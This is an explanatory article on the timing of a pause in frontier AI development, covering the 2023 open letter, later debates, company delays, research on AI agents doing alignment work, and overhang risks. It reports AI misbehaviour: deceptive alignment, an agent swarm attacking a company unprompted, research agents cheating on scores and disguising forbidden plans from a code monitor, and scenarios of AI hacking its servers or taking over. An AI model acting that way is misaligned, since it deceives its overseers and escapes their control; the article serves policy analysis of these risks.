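# Pausing frontier AI: now, or when the danger is near

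## What is a pause on frontier AI, and what is the dispute over its timing?

A pause on frontier AI is a deliberate, temporary stop to the training of AI models more capable than any that exist. Some versions also cover the use of such models inside the companies that build them. A release delay, in which a company keeps training a model but withholds it from the public, is a weaker measure because the company can still use the model itself.

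The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. People who take those risks seriously have argued about pauses ever since, and much of the argument is about timing. Supporters of an early pause want it as soon as governments or companies can arrange it. Supporters of a late pause would wait until AI comes close to catastrophic danger, when researchers would have stronger systems to study and governments would have clearer evidence. A third option is a conditional pause, which the parties agree to in advance and which starts when a stated test result or event occurs.

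### Frontier models and the danger people see in them

A frontier model is one at or beyond the most capable level that any developer has reached. Most are large language models, and each begins as a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers run a very large amount of text through the network, have it predict each next fragment, and adjust the weights slightly after every error. The total amount of calculation is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), from the news site UA.News, describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. Researchers also keep finding better methods (network designs, cleaner data, better rules for adjusting the weights), so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model over time. In post-training,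 developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a person or a program grades. This turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that writes software and operates a computer by itself. Under a ban on large pretraining runs, developers could therefore still improve their methods and post-training, unless the ban covered those too.

People calling for a pause fear that humans will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers shape a model by grading what it does, and they cannot reliably tell its aims from its weights. A model could therefore behave well in tests because good behaviour is rewarded there, and act otherwise once it had the chance. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, where alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. If such a model could also break into computers, copy itself, or do the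 research that produces its more capable successors (recursive self-improvement), people might notice the mistake too late to correct it. Some of the hundreds who marched in London in November 2026 with the campaign group Pause AI UK spoke of human extinction, as Yeni Şafak reported in *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a nearer danger. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism by people who misuse AI, and serious economic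 disruption, among the risks.

### The parts of a pause

People who call for a pause can want very different things. Any proposal has to settle what stops, who stops, what starts the pause, how long it lasts and what ends it. Examples of most of the answers appeared in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic's pause is quite narrow. On 30 November the company said it would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News, citing the notes to Amodei's announcement, reports that smaller internal research will continue, and he concedes that this will make up part of the lost time. In September OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Campaigners tend to ask for more. In *AI should serve us, not tech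 billionaires!* (2026), WeMove Europe petitions the European Union to stop the development of any AI system that shows dangerous capabilities until somebody can guarantee its safety. Other proposals set the limit by training compute, because an inspector can check it before a run begins, whereas nobody quite knows a model's capabilities until the model exists.

Anthropic delayed training alone. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A former software engineer at a November rally outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains a lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. The group behind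 the rally, Stop The AI Race, wants the two countries to negotiate a treaty against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities, according to the Greek site enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* (2026). The German branch of PauseAI, a campaign that began in the Netherlands in 2023, also wants a treaty that binds both countries, according to Sonntagsblatt's *PauseAI* (2026).

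A pause may start at once, on a set date, or on a trigger, which is a measurement or event that the parties name beforehand. It may also start when somebody with the power to stop judges that the brink is near, the brink being the last point at which stopping would still prevent a catastrophe. It may last for a fixed term or until somebody meets an exit condition, which states what they must show before development resumes. WeMove Europe asks for a pause until the companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, but the same petition later asks for one that lasts until governments have drafted a global treaty. Either condition could be met without the other. PauseAI's German members want the condition to be a broad consensus that safety and democratic control are assured. Anthropic is its own judge, and Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if the progress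 on safety does not satisfy him by January.

### The open letter of March 2023

The 2023 letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. Other AI development would continue. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols for advanced AI, so that any system built to them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would meanwhile set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, settle who is liable for harm and fund safety research.

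The letter's signatories were already arguing about timing. They quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of compute. They replied that the point had come. They cited as precedents the restraint that societies have shown over human cloning, changes to the human germline and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The institute's copy of the letter from 5 May 2023 lists 27,565 signatures, and a later copy lists 31,810. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. No leading developer announced the requested pause.

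Six months was a minimum, and the signatories did not tie the end of the pause to any test. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* instead calls for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it.

### The debate of September 2023

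Half a year after the letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing on the EA Forum, the online forum of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about human extinction. *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, the forum's index of the debate, lists about a dozen posts from 16 to 25 September. Scott Alexander summarized the exchange in *Pause For Thought* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He noted that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would make things better. They roughly agreed that in a successful pause, governments would ban models that took more training compute than GPT-4, leave smaller models alone or regulate them, monitor the domestic supply of advanced chips, and deny chips to countries that refused to join.

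Alexander sorted the opinions into five groups. The simple pause is what the letter itself requested, a stop of six months or perhaps somewhat longer. The organisers could find nobody to argue for it. According to Alexander, the letter was such a diluted compromise that each signatory had signed it to support some other position. Most participants thought that the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. After the pause, the world would be back where it started, except that improved chips could allow a sudden jump in capability (a compute overhang) and rivals who had ignored the pause would have caught up.

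A surgical pause is a short pause timed for just before dangerous AI arrives. Its supporters reason that a few months are most useful then, because safety researchers work better when they have advanced models to experiment on. The pause's length depends on the lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Alexander wrote that if the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the right pause would last 1.9999 years. The leading company could do this alone by using its lead to work on safety, and he reported that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something similar, though not equally believably. He also noted a problem with the idea, that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is. Supporters answered that one should be very conservative about both.

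Others wanted to stop until society had prepared itself, which Alexander called a regulatory pause. David Manheim proposed an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would readily approve small systems and test frontier models for danger, for instance by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Regulators are often overcautious, but Alexander argued that this is tolerable if the technology they are delaying might destroy the world. The argument for such an agency fails if a model can deceive its examiners or is dangerous even inside the testing facility, and people who expect that favored a total stop instead. Rob Bensinger defended this position, and Alexander thought it underlay Holly Elmore's case for campaigning among the general public. Alexander thought a total stop might gain a few decades, but that methods and hardware would eventually improve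 until someone could train a cutting-edge system on a laptop.

The last group wanted no pause. Nora Belrose predicted that a pause would lead to illegal laboratories, that the least careful researchers would take jobs in countries without one, and that safety research would have to wait for government approval. She expected the debate over when to lift the pause to become a culture war largely unconnected to the state of safety research. Her post drew 167 comments, the most of any in the index. Alexander found almost all the real engagement there and complained that elsewhere people posted their manifestos and left. Matthew Barnett worried that a temporary pause might never end, and pointed to moratoria that had become permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

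Alexander himself was willing to try a regulatory or a surgical pause. It would be strong if many countries joined, and otherwise weak enough not to give hostile states the lead. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. But he also thought a world that never gets AI would more likely than not face ruin or steep decline within a century, so he did not want an indefinite pause. Elmore wrote to him to dispute his categories. She said most people campaigning for a pause want a long one, so that alignment research can succeed, or governments can put effective rules in place, or people can at least stay alive if alignment proves impossible.

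Of the five groups, only the surgical pause is defined by its timing, but it has no rule for when to start, so somebody has to judge when the time has come. Another participant, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company, proposed a rule. Regulators would run standard tests, and a developer would have to stop when a model reached a set level, for example when it could do 80 per cent of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive unaided, with 80 per cent reliability. The developer could resume after showing that the associated risk would not arise. The researcher argued that such a pause would come when there were better models to study and more will to stop, and that it would be easier to enact because nobody would have to give up what they are already doing. Manheim replied that international agreements take years to negotiate. His own plan was for a pause that would begin in two years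 and last until there was a treaty, and he thought even that was behind schedule.

### Grace's list

The argument over timing took its present form in mid-2026, when Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, listed four reasons she often heard from people who want to pause AI at some point but not yet, and replied to each.

- A pause at the last possible moment would give researchers the most advanced AI possible to help with safety research while it lasted. Grace replies that nobody can stop development at the precise second they decide to. Braking takes a while, and during that while the danger goes on growing.
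- There is a limited stock of "pausing credit", enough for a few months say, and whoever spends it now will not have it when it matters. Grace thinks that a pause now would make a later one much more likely. Many people withhold support because they believe that a pause is impossible, and having built the machinery once makes it easier to use again. She adds that one does not want to attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when everything depends on it.
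- If AI does not then turn out to be on the point of destroying the world, the public may turn against safety measures of every kind, especially if the pause has done economic harm. In Grace's view the public already dislikes AI a great deal and feels powerless, partly because people accept the story that technological progress is unstoppable. The sight of institutions changing its course would rouse them.
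- The models are not dangerous yet. Grace answers that some seem to be somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that they are improving very fast. To begin only when everyone is confident of the danger would be to begin far too late.

She claimed only that these replies are at least as likely to be true as the reasons they answer. Several readers asked what "now" would mean in practice, such as a ban on training runs above some compute limit or a moratorium on data centres in one country. One of them took the post as a challenge to anyone who favours some pause later to give a good reason for not wanting the same pause today. Another objected that "pausing credit" is a poor name for what limits a pause, which is the lead over developers who do not stop. That limit matters much less for a broad international halt than for one country or company acting alone.

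Michael Dickens supports Grace's case in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026). He argues against people who would wait to pause until AI reaches human level, meaning it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. They think that AI is not catastrophically dangerous before then, and that AI at that level will help with safety research. Dickens expects a pause to be harder to achieve by then, mainly because continuing would be so profitable. He adds in a footnote that by the time campaigners have won over politicians and worked out the policy, "as soon as possible" may already have become "at human level".

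### Three choices, and who makes them

People who say "not yet" to stopping development now may mean either of two things. They may want governments to put off the whole decision until the danger is plain, which takes no diplomacy. Or they may want development to continue while governments agree now, with each other or with the companies, on the point at which it will stop. Such an agreement takes as much diplomacy as an immediate stop, perhaps more, because the parties have to settle what triggers the pause as well as how to monitor it and when it ends.

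Some common arguments apply to one of these courses but not the others. If present models are harmless, that is a reason against stopping now, but not against agreeing now. Alexander similarly argued that the objection that China will never agree is not a reason to avoid starting talks, since governments could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others did. A surgical pause differs from a conditional pause in that the company planning it has made no commitment that outsiders could check, although the two look alike and were discussed under one heading in 2023.

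Grace, Dickens, PauseAI and the marchers in London want to stop now, or as soon as anyone can arrange it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took the same position in the 2023 debate. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 per cent, was not sure that even decades would be enough to develop the necessary protections, and wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. Most of these people are asking for a treaty, so in practice a pause could begin only after negotiations.

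It is harder to identify who would leave the decision until later. Grace says that she hears the view often, but neither she nor Dickens names anyone who holds it. Amodei has used its central argument to reach a different conclusion. He thinks that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the alignment of that period's models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, well used, would greatly reduce the risk. He therefore thinks the time has come to slow down, but not to halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build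 AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

The leading companies have nonetheless moved towards something like the middle course. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026). In his November essay Amodei asks for a law that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. That is close to a conditional pause, though he prefers another name for it. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company. They insist on the need to keep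 building smarter AI, and propose that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. At the first threshold, they would mainly check whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have grown more capable.

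## Does a pause buy more safety if it comes later?

Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria is part of a longer argument for delaying a pause. People who make this argument assume that a pause will be short, and they think it would do more good later. (Whether society gets only one pause is a separate dispute.) The stronger models available then would be better subjects for experiments and could do part of the research themselves. AI would also be speeding up AI development, so a month's pause would hold back more progress than it would now.

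### The case for waiting

Engineers usually get complicated things to work by building them, watching them fail and changing them. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose 2023) argued that a pause would break this loop, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought people could already align fairly well. As evidence, she cited the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, which she treated as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued philosophy online and ran occasional toy experiments. She wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, had since admitted that its efforts failed. She expected false but plausible speculation to become orthodoxy during another pause, since no experiment could refute it.

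Belrose opposed pausing at any time, and her example only partly supports waiting. Before 2020 the field had almost nothing to experiment on, whereas researchers who paused in late 2026 would still have models that can run experiments for days. Whether waiting is better depends on how much more researchers would learn from the next generation of models than from this one, and the poor record of theory without models cannot settle that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is among those who expect them to learn a lot more, and he uses the term "safety windfall" for the burst of progress that would follow.

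Stronger models could also do the research themselves. In April 2026 the EA Forum held a week of discussion on improving the long-run future as well as surviving into it (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant asked why the philosopher Will MacAskill, by the participant's account, wanted a pause only after AI reaches human level. The participant thought a pause now would give people time to plan, and to make the first human-level AIs competent advisers on moral questions.

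Tom Davidson of Forethought, the research group that published the essays under discussion, replied that in each case a pause would be significantly more beneficial, "plausibly by 10x", if it came when AI could help a lot with the problem. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. Taken literally, a factor of ten means that a six-month pause at the right moment would do as much good as a five-year pause today. Davidson gave no calculation and called his view very tentative. He also supported efforts to bring a pause closer, because the world might well need one within two years.

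Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed scenarios of advanced AI, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that the main question about any pause is what happens during it. He thinks a pause does more good when AI is more powerful, and especially when it is changing faster. He expects change to become fastest once AI can automate the work of improving AI, which is also when he thinks an AI takeover or a threat to nuclear deterrence becomes a real possibility.

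Suppose, using invented numbers, that at today's pace developers would take 24 months to get from models that are useful but containable to models that could escape control. A six-month pause during that period makes it 30 months, a quarter longer. If AI has made research six times as fast, the same progress takes four months, and a six-month pause makes it ten, two and a half times as long. Shulman thinks it could matter enormously whether people have six months or two for some of the work of aligning AI. The acceleration he describes may not be far off. *AI #193*, part of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly survey of AI news, notes that Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders it may "imminently" meet its own definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated.

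In both versions of the example, though, the pause adds six months. The later six months are worth more only if researchers cannot do the work beforehand, or if they learn much more in the early weeks with a new kind of model than in the twentieth month with an old one. So the argument about speed depends on the argument about experiments. Someone who thinks researchers could do most of the work on today's models has much less reason to save the pause for a faster period.

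Shulman also thinks that an early voluntary pause would shift influence to the companies least worried about the dangers, because the most worried would be the ones to stop. The same would happen between countries. The leaders would then have less slack to slow down when it mattered. He would most like an international deal that regulates the pace of progress while AI is taking over AI research. His second choice is a race between large blocs of countries in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. He ranks a close race between companies as the worst of the three. He did not support the 2023 letter's six-month pause, but said that he might feel differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. Much of his case is therefore against a weak early pause, and it applies less to the treaty that most campaigners for an early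 pause now want.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Davidson's reply depends on how much AI can help, and two experiments from the summer of 2026 give some idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of other models. They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's false belief), power-seeking, and reward hacking (exploiting a scoring rule while missing its purpose).

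For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the training had closed. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

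The leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a human researcher earned $150 an hour.

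Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. The finding that the agents did not need human guidance is more informative. Thirty new runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

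The team also used one model to align a slightly stronger one, which is close to what a late pause would rely on. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, it brought that version to 65 per cent on a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through long training on other tasks.

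Most of the models that the agents repaired were very small by current standards, with roughly two to seven billion weights. So at least some safety research requires a capable AI researcher but can be done on much weaker models. AI capable enough to do that kind of research already existed in August 2026, four months after Davidson's comment. The case for waiting until AI can help significantly therefore needs to specify which safety work it would help with, since it already seems able to help with well-measured failures.

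Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One asked how to understand and control the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike what it learned from. They gave each question to an agent running on the same Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credits, computing power and the open internet. The researchers, who had spent months on these questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. On a scale of one to six, the persona paper got a two and the other a one, both rejections.

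The agents did all the engineering but lacked judgement. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. They started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but dropped them after testing on small or artificial datasets. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and raised many of the objections that the humans later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and hardly ever changed course. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

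Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. But Chen's agents and Kirgis's agents used the same underlying model, so the difference between the results probably comes from the tasks. Chen's agents could see from a score, within an hour or so, whether they were getting closer to a target that humans had chosen. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how AI agents create benchmarks, found that humans still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues had left the creation of benchmarks to humans.

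This limits how large Davidson's factor could be, if it means a gain in speed. If a fifth of safety research is judgement that AI cannot speed up, even infinitely fast help with the rest would make the whole only five times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least nine tenths of the work. The share that needs human judgement will probably shrink as models improve, which is a reason to expect more from a later pause. Nobody seems to have measured the current share.

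### Capability research speeds up too

The same agents can also make models more capable, and they may be better at that than at making them safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the main reason. A researcher who wants a more capable model can train it, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. A researcher who wants an aligned model needs to know whether it would do something terrible if it had the chance, which is too dangerous to test directly. So alignment researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much these show. Experts disagree about such judgements and can all be wrong.

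Bowkis and colleagues fear that AI agents will produce safety research that is convincing but wrong, even if the agents have no hidden aims. People train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some would be errors that humans rarely make, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the tested model can read. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. Three tests that each miss a deceptive model one time in ten will together miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if all three fail for the same reason. In most sciences somebody eventually corrects a mistake, but a mistaken conclusion that a very capable model is safe might lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it.

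Chen and colleagues expect a lag as well. Their agents could try so many ideas because each took half an hour to train. The more worrying failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Alignment would then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. In November 2026 Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, underperforms on safety research tasks. If that means it does worse on them than on comparable capability work, the result fits this argument. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic presented its own agents as a way for safety research to keep pace.

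How much this weakens the case for waiting depends on what the pause covers. If it stops all capability research, it doesn't matter during the pause that the models are better at that research. All their effort could go into safety, and a late pause would bring the benefit that Davidson expects. If it covers only the largest training runs, as Anthropic's six-week delay does, the models can still be used to find better training methods, and a late pause might widen the gap it was supposed to close.

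The asymmetry also matters before any pause begins. The longer developers wait for models that are useful to safety researchers, the more those models speed up progress toward dangerous ones, and the shorter the period in which they are useful but not yet dangerous. Davidson suspected that, for the same total delay, slowing down would be better than stopping, since researchers could then work on each problem as it arose. This fits the evidence on agents fairly well, because slowing down would let safety researchers use each new generation for longer and wouldn't require anyone to pick the best moment to pause. Amodei now proposes something similar.

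### Experiments near the brink

In a late pause, researchers would have the best AI systems to study, but those systems would also be the most dangerous to work with. Shulman described this stage in the interview as one in which AI might hack the servers it runs on and undermine all of its developers' safety provisions. He rightly gave this as a reason for wanting more time at that point, but researchers would have to work under the same danger. Belrose's loop of trial and correction assumes that people survive the errors, and at that stage they might not.

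A stronger model is also not always easier to learn from. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported concerns in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. Researchers can learn a good deal from a model that reveals its reasoning and makes clumsy mistakes, but they might learn less, at greater risk, from a more capable model that hides its reasoning and mistakes.

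Using such a model as a researcher adds another difficulty, because its developers would be relying on its work to decide whether they can trust it. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their agents' attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. Usually the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of these attempts became a method that the team reported. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection and that others might. Present agents are also poor at catching cheating. Those tested in *Aligning Autoresearch* could not reliably locate reward hacks.

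Developers could use an older, better understood model as the researcher, as Chen's team did with Sonnet 5, and keep the new one isolated. That is safer, but it gives up some of the research ability that was the reason for waiting. Or they could stop testing the new model as well as training it, as OpenAI did in September. A pause that forbids running the model removes the danger of experiments, but also the advantage of having a stronger model to experiment on.

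### Which work gains from waiting

The strongest argument for a late pause is that nobody can audit a model before it exists, and some failures will be new. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark, either because it first appears at the frontier or because it seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. For auditing, even a short pause after a new model finishes training and before its developer uses it widely is more useful than a longer pause a year earlier.

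Work on failures that researchers can already measure gains less from a later pause. Stronger agents will no doubt do this work better, but the agents of 2026 do it cheaply and have plenty left to do.

It is disputed how much AI will help with philosophy, strategy and the theory of alignment. The participant debating Davidson replied that AI may be particularly bad at these subjects, because training needs either a lot of data or quick feedback, and they offer little of either. If so, waiting would produce models that speed up mathematics, programming and the manipulation of people much more than the thinking society most needs. The models might even set that thinking back by supplying persuasive bad arguments. Davidson answered that philosophy requires only thought, so AI might speed it up more than science, which needs laboratories, and that models had been pretty good at philosophy so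 far. Kirgis's agents are some evidence for the participant's view, since they failed at deciding what would count as an answer. Davidson may still be right, but it is hard to see how anyone would check, because the people grading the philosophy would have the same difficulty as the people grading the safety research.

Improving security, laws and institutions mostly takes time. Companies have to protect their models from theft, and governments have to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate with each other. A six-month pause gives them six more months whether it comes next year or three years later, so they gain little from waiting. Waiting also risks the harm coming before the pause, which could happen if Amodei is right about how soon a swarm of agents could do great damage.

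Better AI could help here too. In the same interview, Shulman said that trustworthy AI advisers could greatly improve how governments handle a crisis like the COVID-19 pandemic, and could help rival states reach agreements. But he also said that nobody can yet make sure that a model from another company or country has no hidden loyalties, and that a state behind in AI would find it hardest to check. So the advisers might arrive before the parties to a treaty had reason to trust them. In the meantime, he thought intense work on alignment and giving governments the ability to supervise AI companies should take priority by a wide margin over an early pause. Neither requires anyone to stop, but governments that mean to pause late would need to be able to supervise the companies before they could carry out the pause.

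## Would a pause store up a sudden jump in capability?

During a pause, developers stop training stronger models, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. Whoever trains the next model afterwards could use all the new chips and ideas, and capability might then rise within months by as much as it would otherwise have risen over the whole pause. People call this stored potential an overhang, and the risk of one was among the main objections to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. It also affects the choice of when to pause, because a later pause may begin with more chips and faster research.

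### Compute overhang and algorithmic overhang

Compute overhang is computing power that becomes available during a pause, when nobody is allowed to train a stronger model with it. Companies would use the chips to serve customers, and could switch many of them to training on the day the pause ended.

Algorithmic overhang is the accumulation of better training methods during a pause. If researchers find a way to get the same result with a third of the computation, then after the pause a company can use the chips it already had to train a model that would previously have needed three times as many.

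Compute overhang and algorithmic overhang need different remedies. A government can count chips and require their owners to register them, but a training method may be a few lines of code that a few dozen people understand. Keeping a limit on training compute after the pause would contain the compute overhang but not the algorithmic one, because better methods get more capability out of whatever compute the limit allows.

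If a pause covered only training, existing models would still get somewhat stronger, so some of the gain would arrive before the pause ended. As Belrose pointed out, language models do better when they can draft many answers, compare them and check their own work, and cheaper hardware lets them do more of this.

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps. When progress is steady, each model is only modestly stronger than the last, so researchers can use well-tested models to help align the next generation. After a jump, the new model may be too far ahead of any model they trust for this to work. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* starts from the same worry and adds that society would have less time to adjust to each level of capability before a higher one appeared.

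Even a complete overhang would not make AI more capable than it would have been without the pause. Suppose developers take six months to catch up fully after a one-year pause. Eighteen months after the pause began, AI is as capable as it would have been anyway, but people have had an extra year with the old models and only six months for progress that would otherwise have taken eighteen. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much safety work they can do with the old models. If Belrose is right that they can do little, the pause wastes a year and then shortens the period that matters. If they can do a lot, faster progress later may be worth accepting.

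### What would keep growing

The compute in a training run is the calculation a dollar buys multiplied by the dollars the developer spends. It can therefore grow because chips do more calculation per dollar, or because developers spend more, mostly by using more chips at once or running them for longer.

Chips would almost certainly keep getting cheaper during a pause. Most pause proposals leave out hardware research, and Belrose argued that it is politically much harder to stop because the same chips are used in games, consumer electronics and scientific computing. She used the trend from 2006 to 2021, when the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it grows by about a third each year and sixteenfold in ten years.

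Cheaper chips explain a small part of recent growth in training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.3, higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of 3.8. So the compute overhang after a short pause depends mostly on whether companies keep buying chips while they aren't allowed to train with them.

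Investors seem to have expected a slowdown to reduce spending on chips. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, shares in the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel fell by 3, 4 and 6 per cent respectively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Analysts told the newspaper that companies would go on serving customers with their current models, and one of them, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown. One day's trading on talk of a voluntary slowdown is weak evidence of how a binding pause of several years would affect spending. Some demand for chips depends on each new model being better than the last, and lenders might not finance data centres for training runs with no set date. A short pause with a known end would probably reduce spending least, since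 companies would want to be ready to resume training.

### One year, worked through

Better methods add to the gains from growing compute. Epoch's estimates of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to sixfold a year, so a developer needs between a third and a sixth of the compute to reach the same result a year later. The uncertainty is wide, partly because researchers have to infer the figure from models that differ in many ways at once. Multiplying this rate by the growth rate of compute gives combined growth of 15 to 30 times a year.

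Suppose every developer in the world pauses for exactly one year. The table gives the size of the step from the last model before the pause to the first one after it. In the rows with flat spending, developers spend no more on the first training run after the pause than on the last one before it. Half speed means researchers make six months of progress on methods during the year. The last column converts the step into months of progress at the usual rate.

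| During the pause | Compute | Methods | Combined | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and methods keep their pace | 5x | 3x to 6x | 15x to 30x | 12 months |
| Spending keeps its pace, methods at half speed | 5x | 1.7x to 2.4x | 9x to 12x | about 9 months |
| Flat spending, methods keep their pace | 1.3x | 3x to 6x | 4x to 8x | 6 to 7 months |
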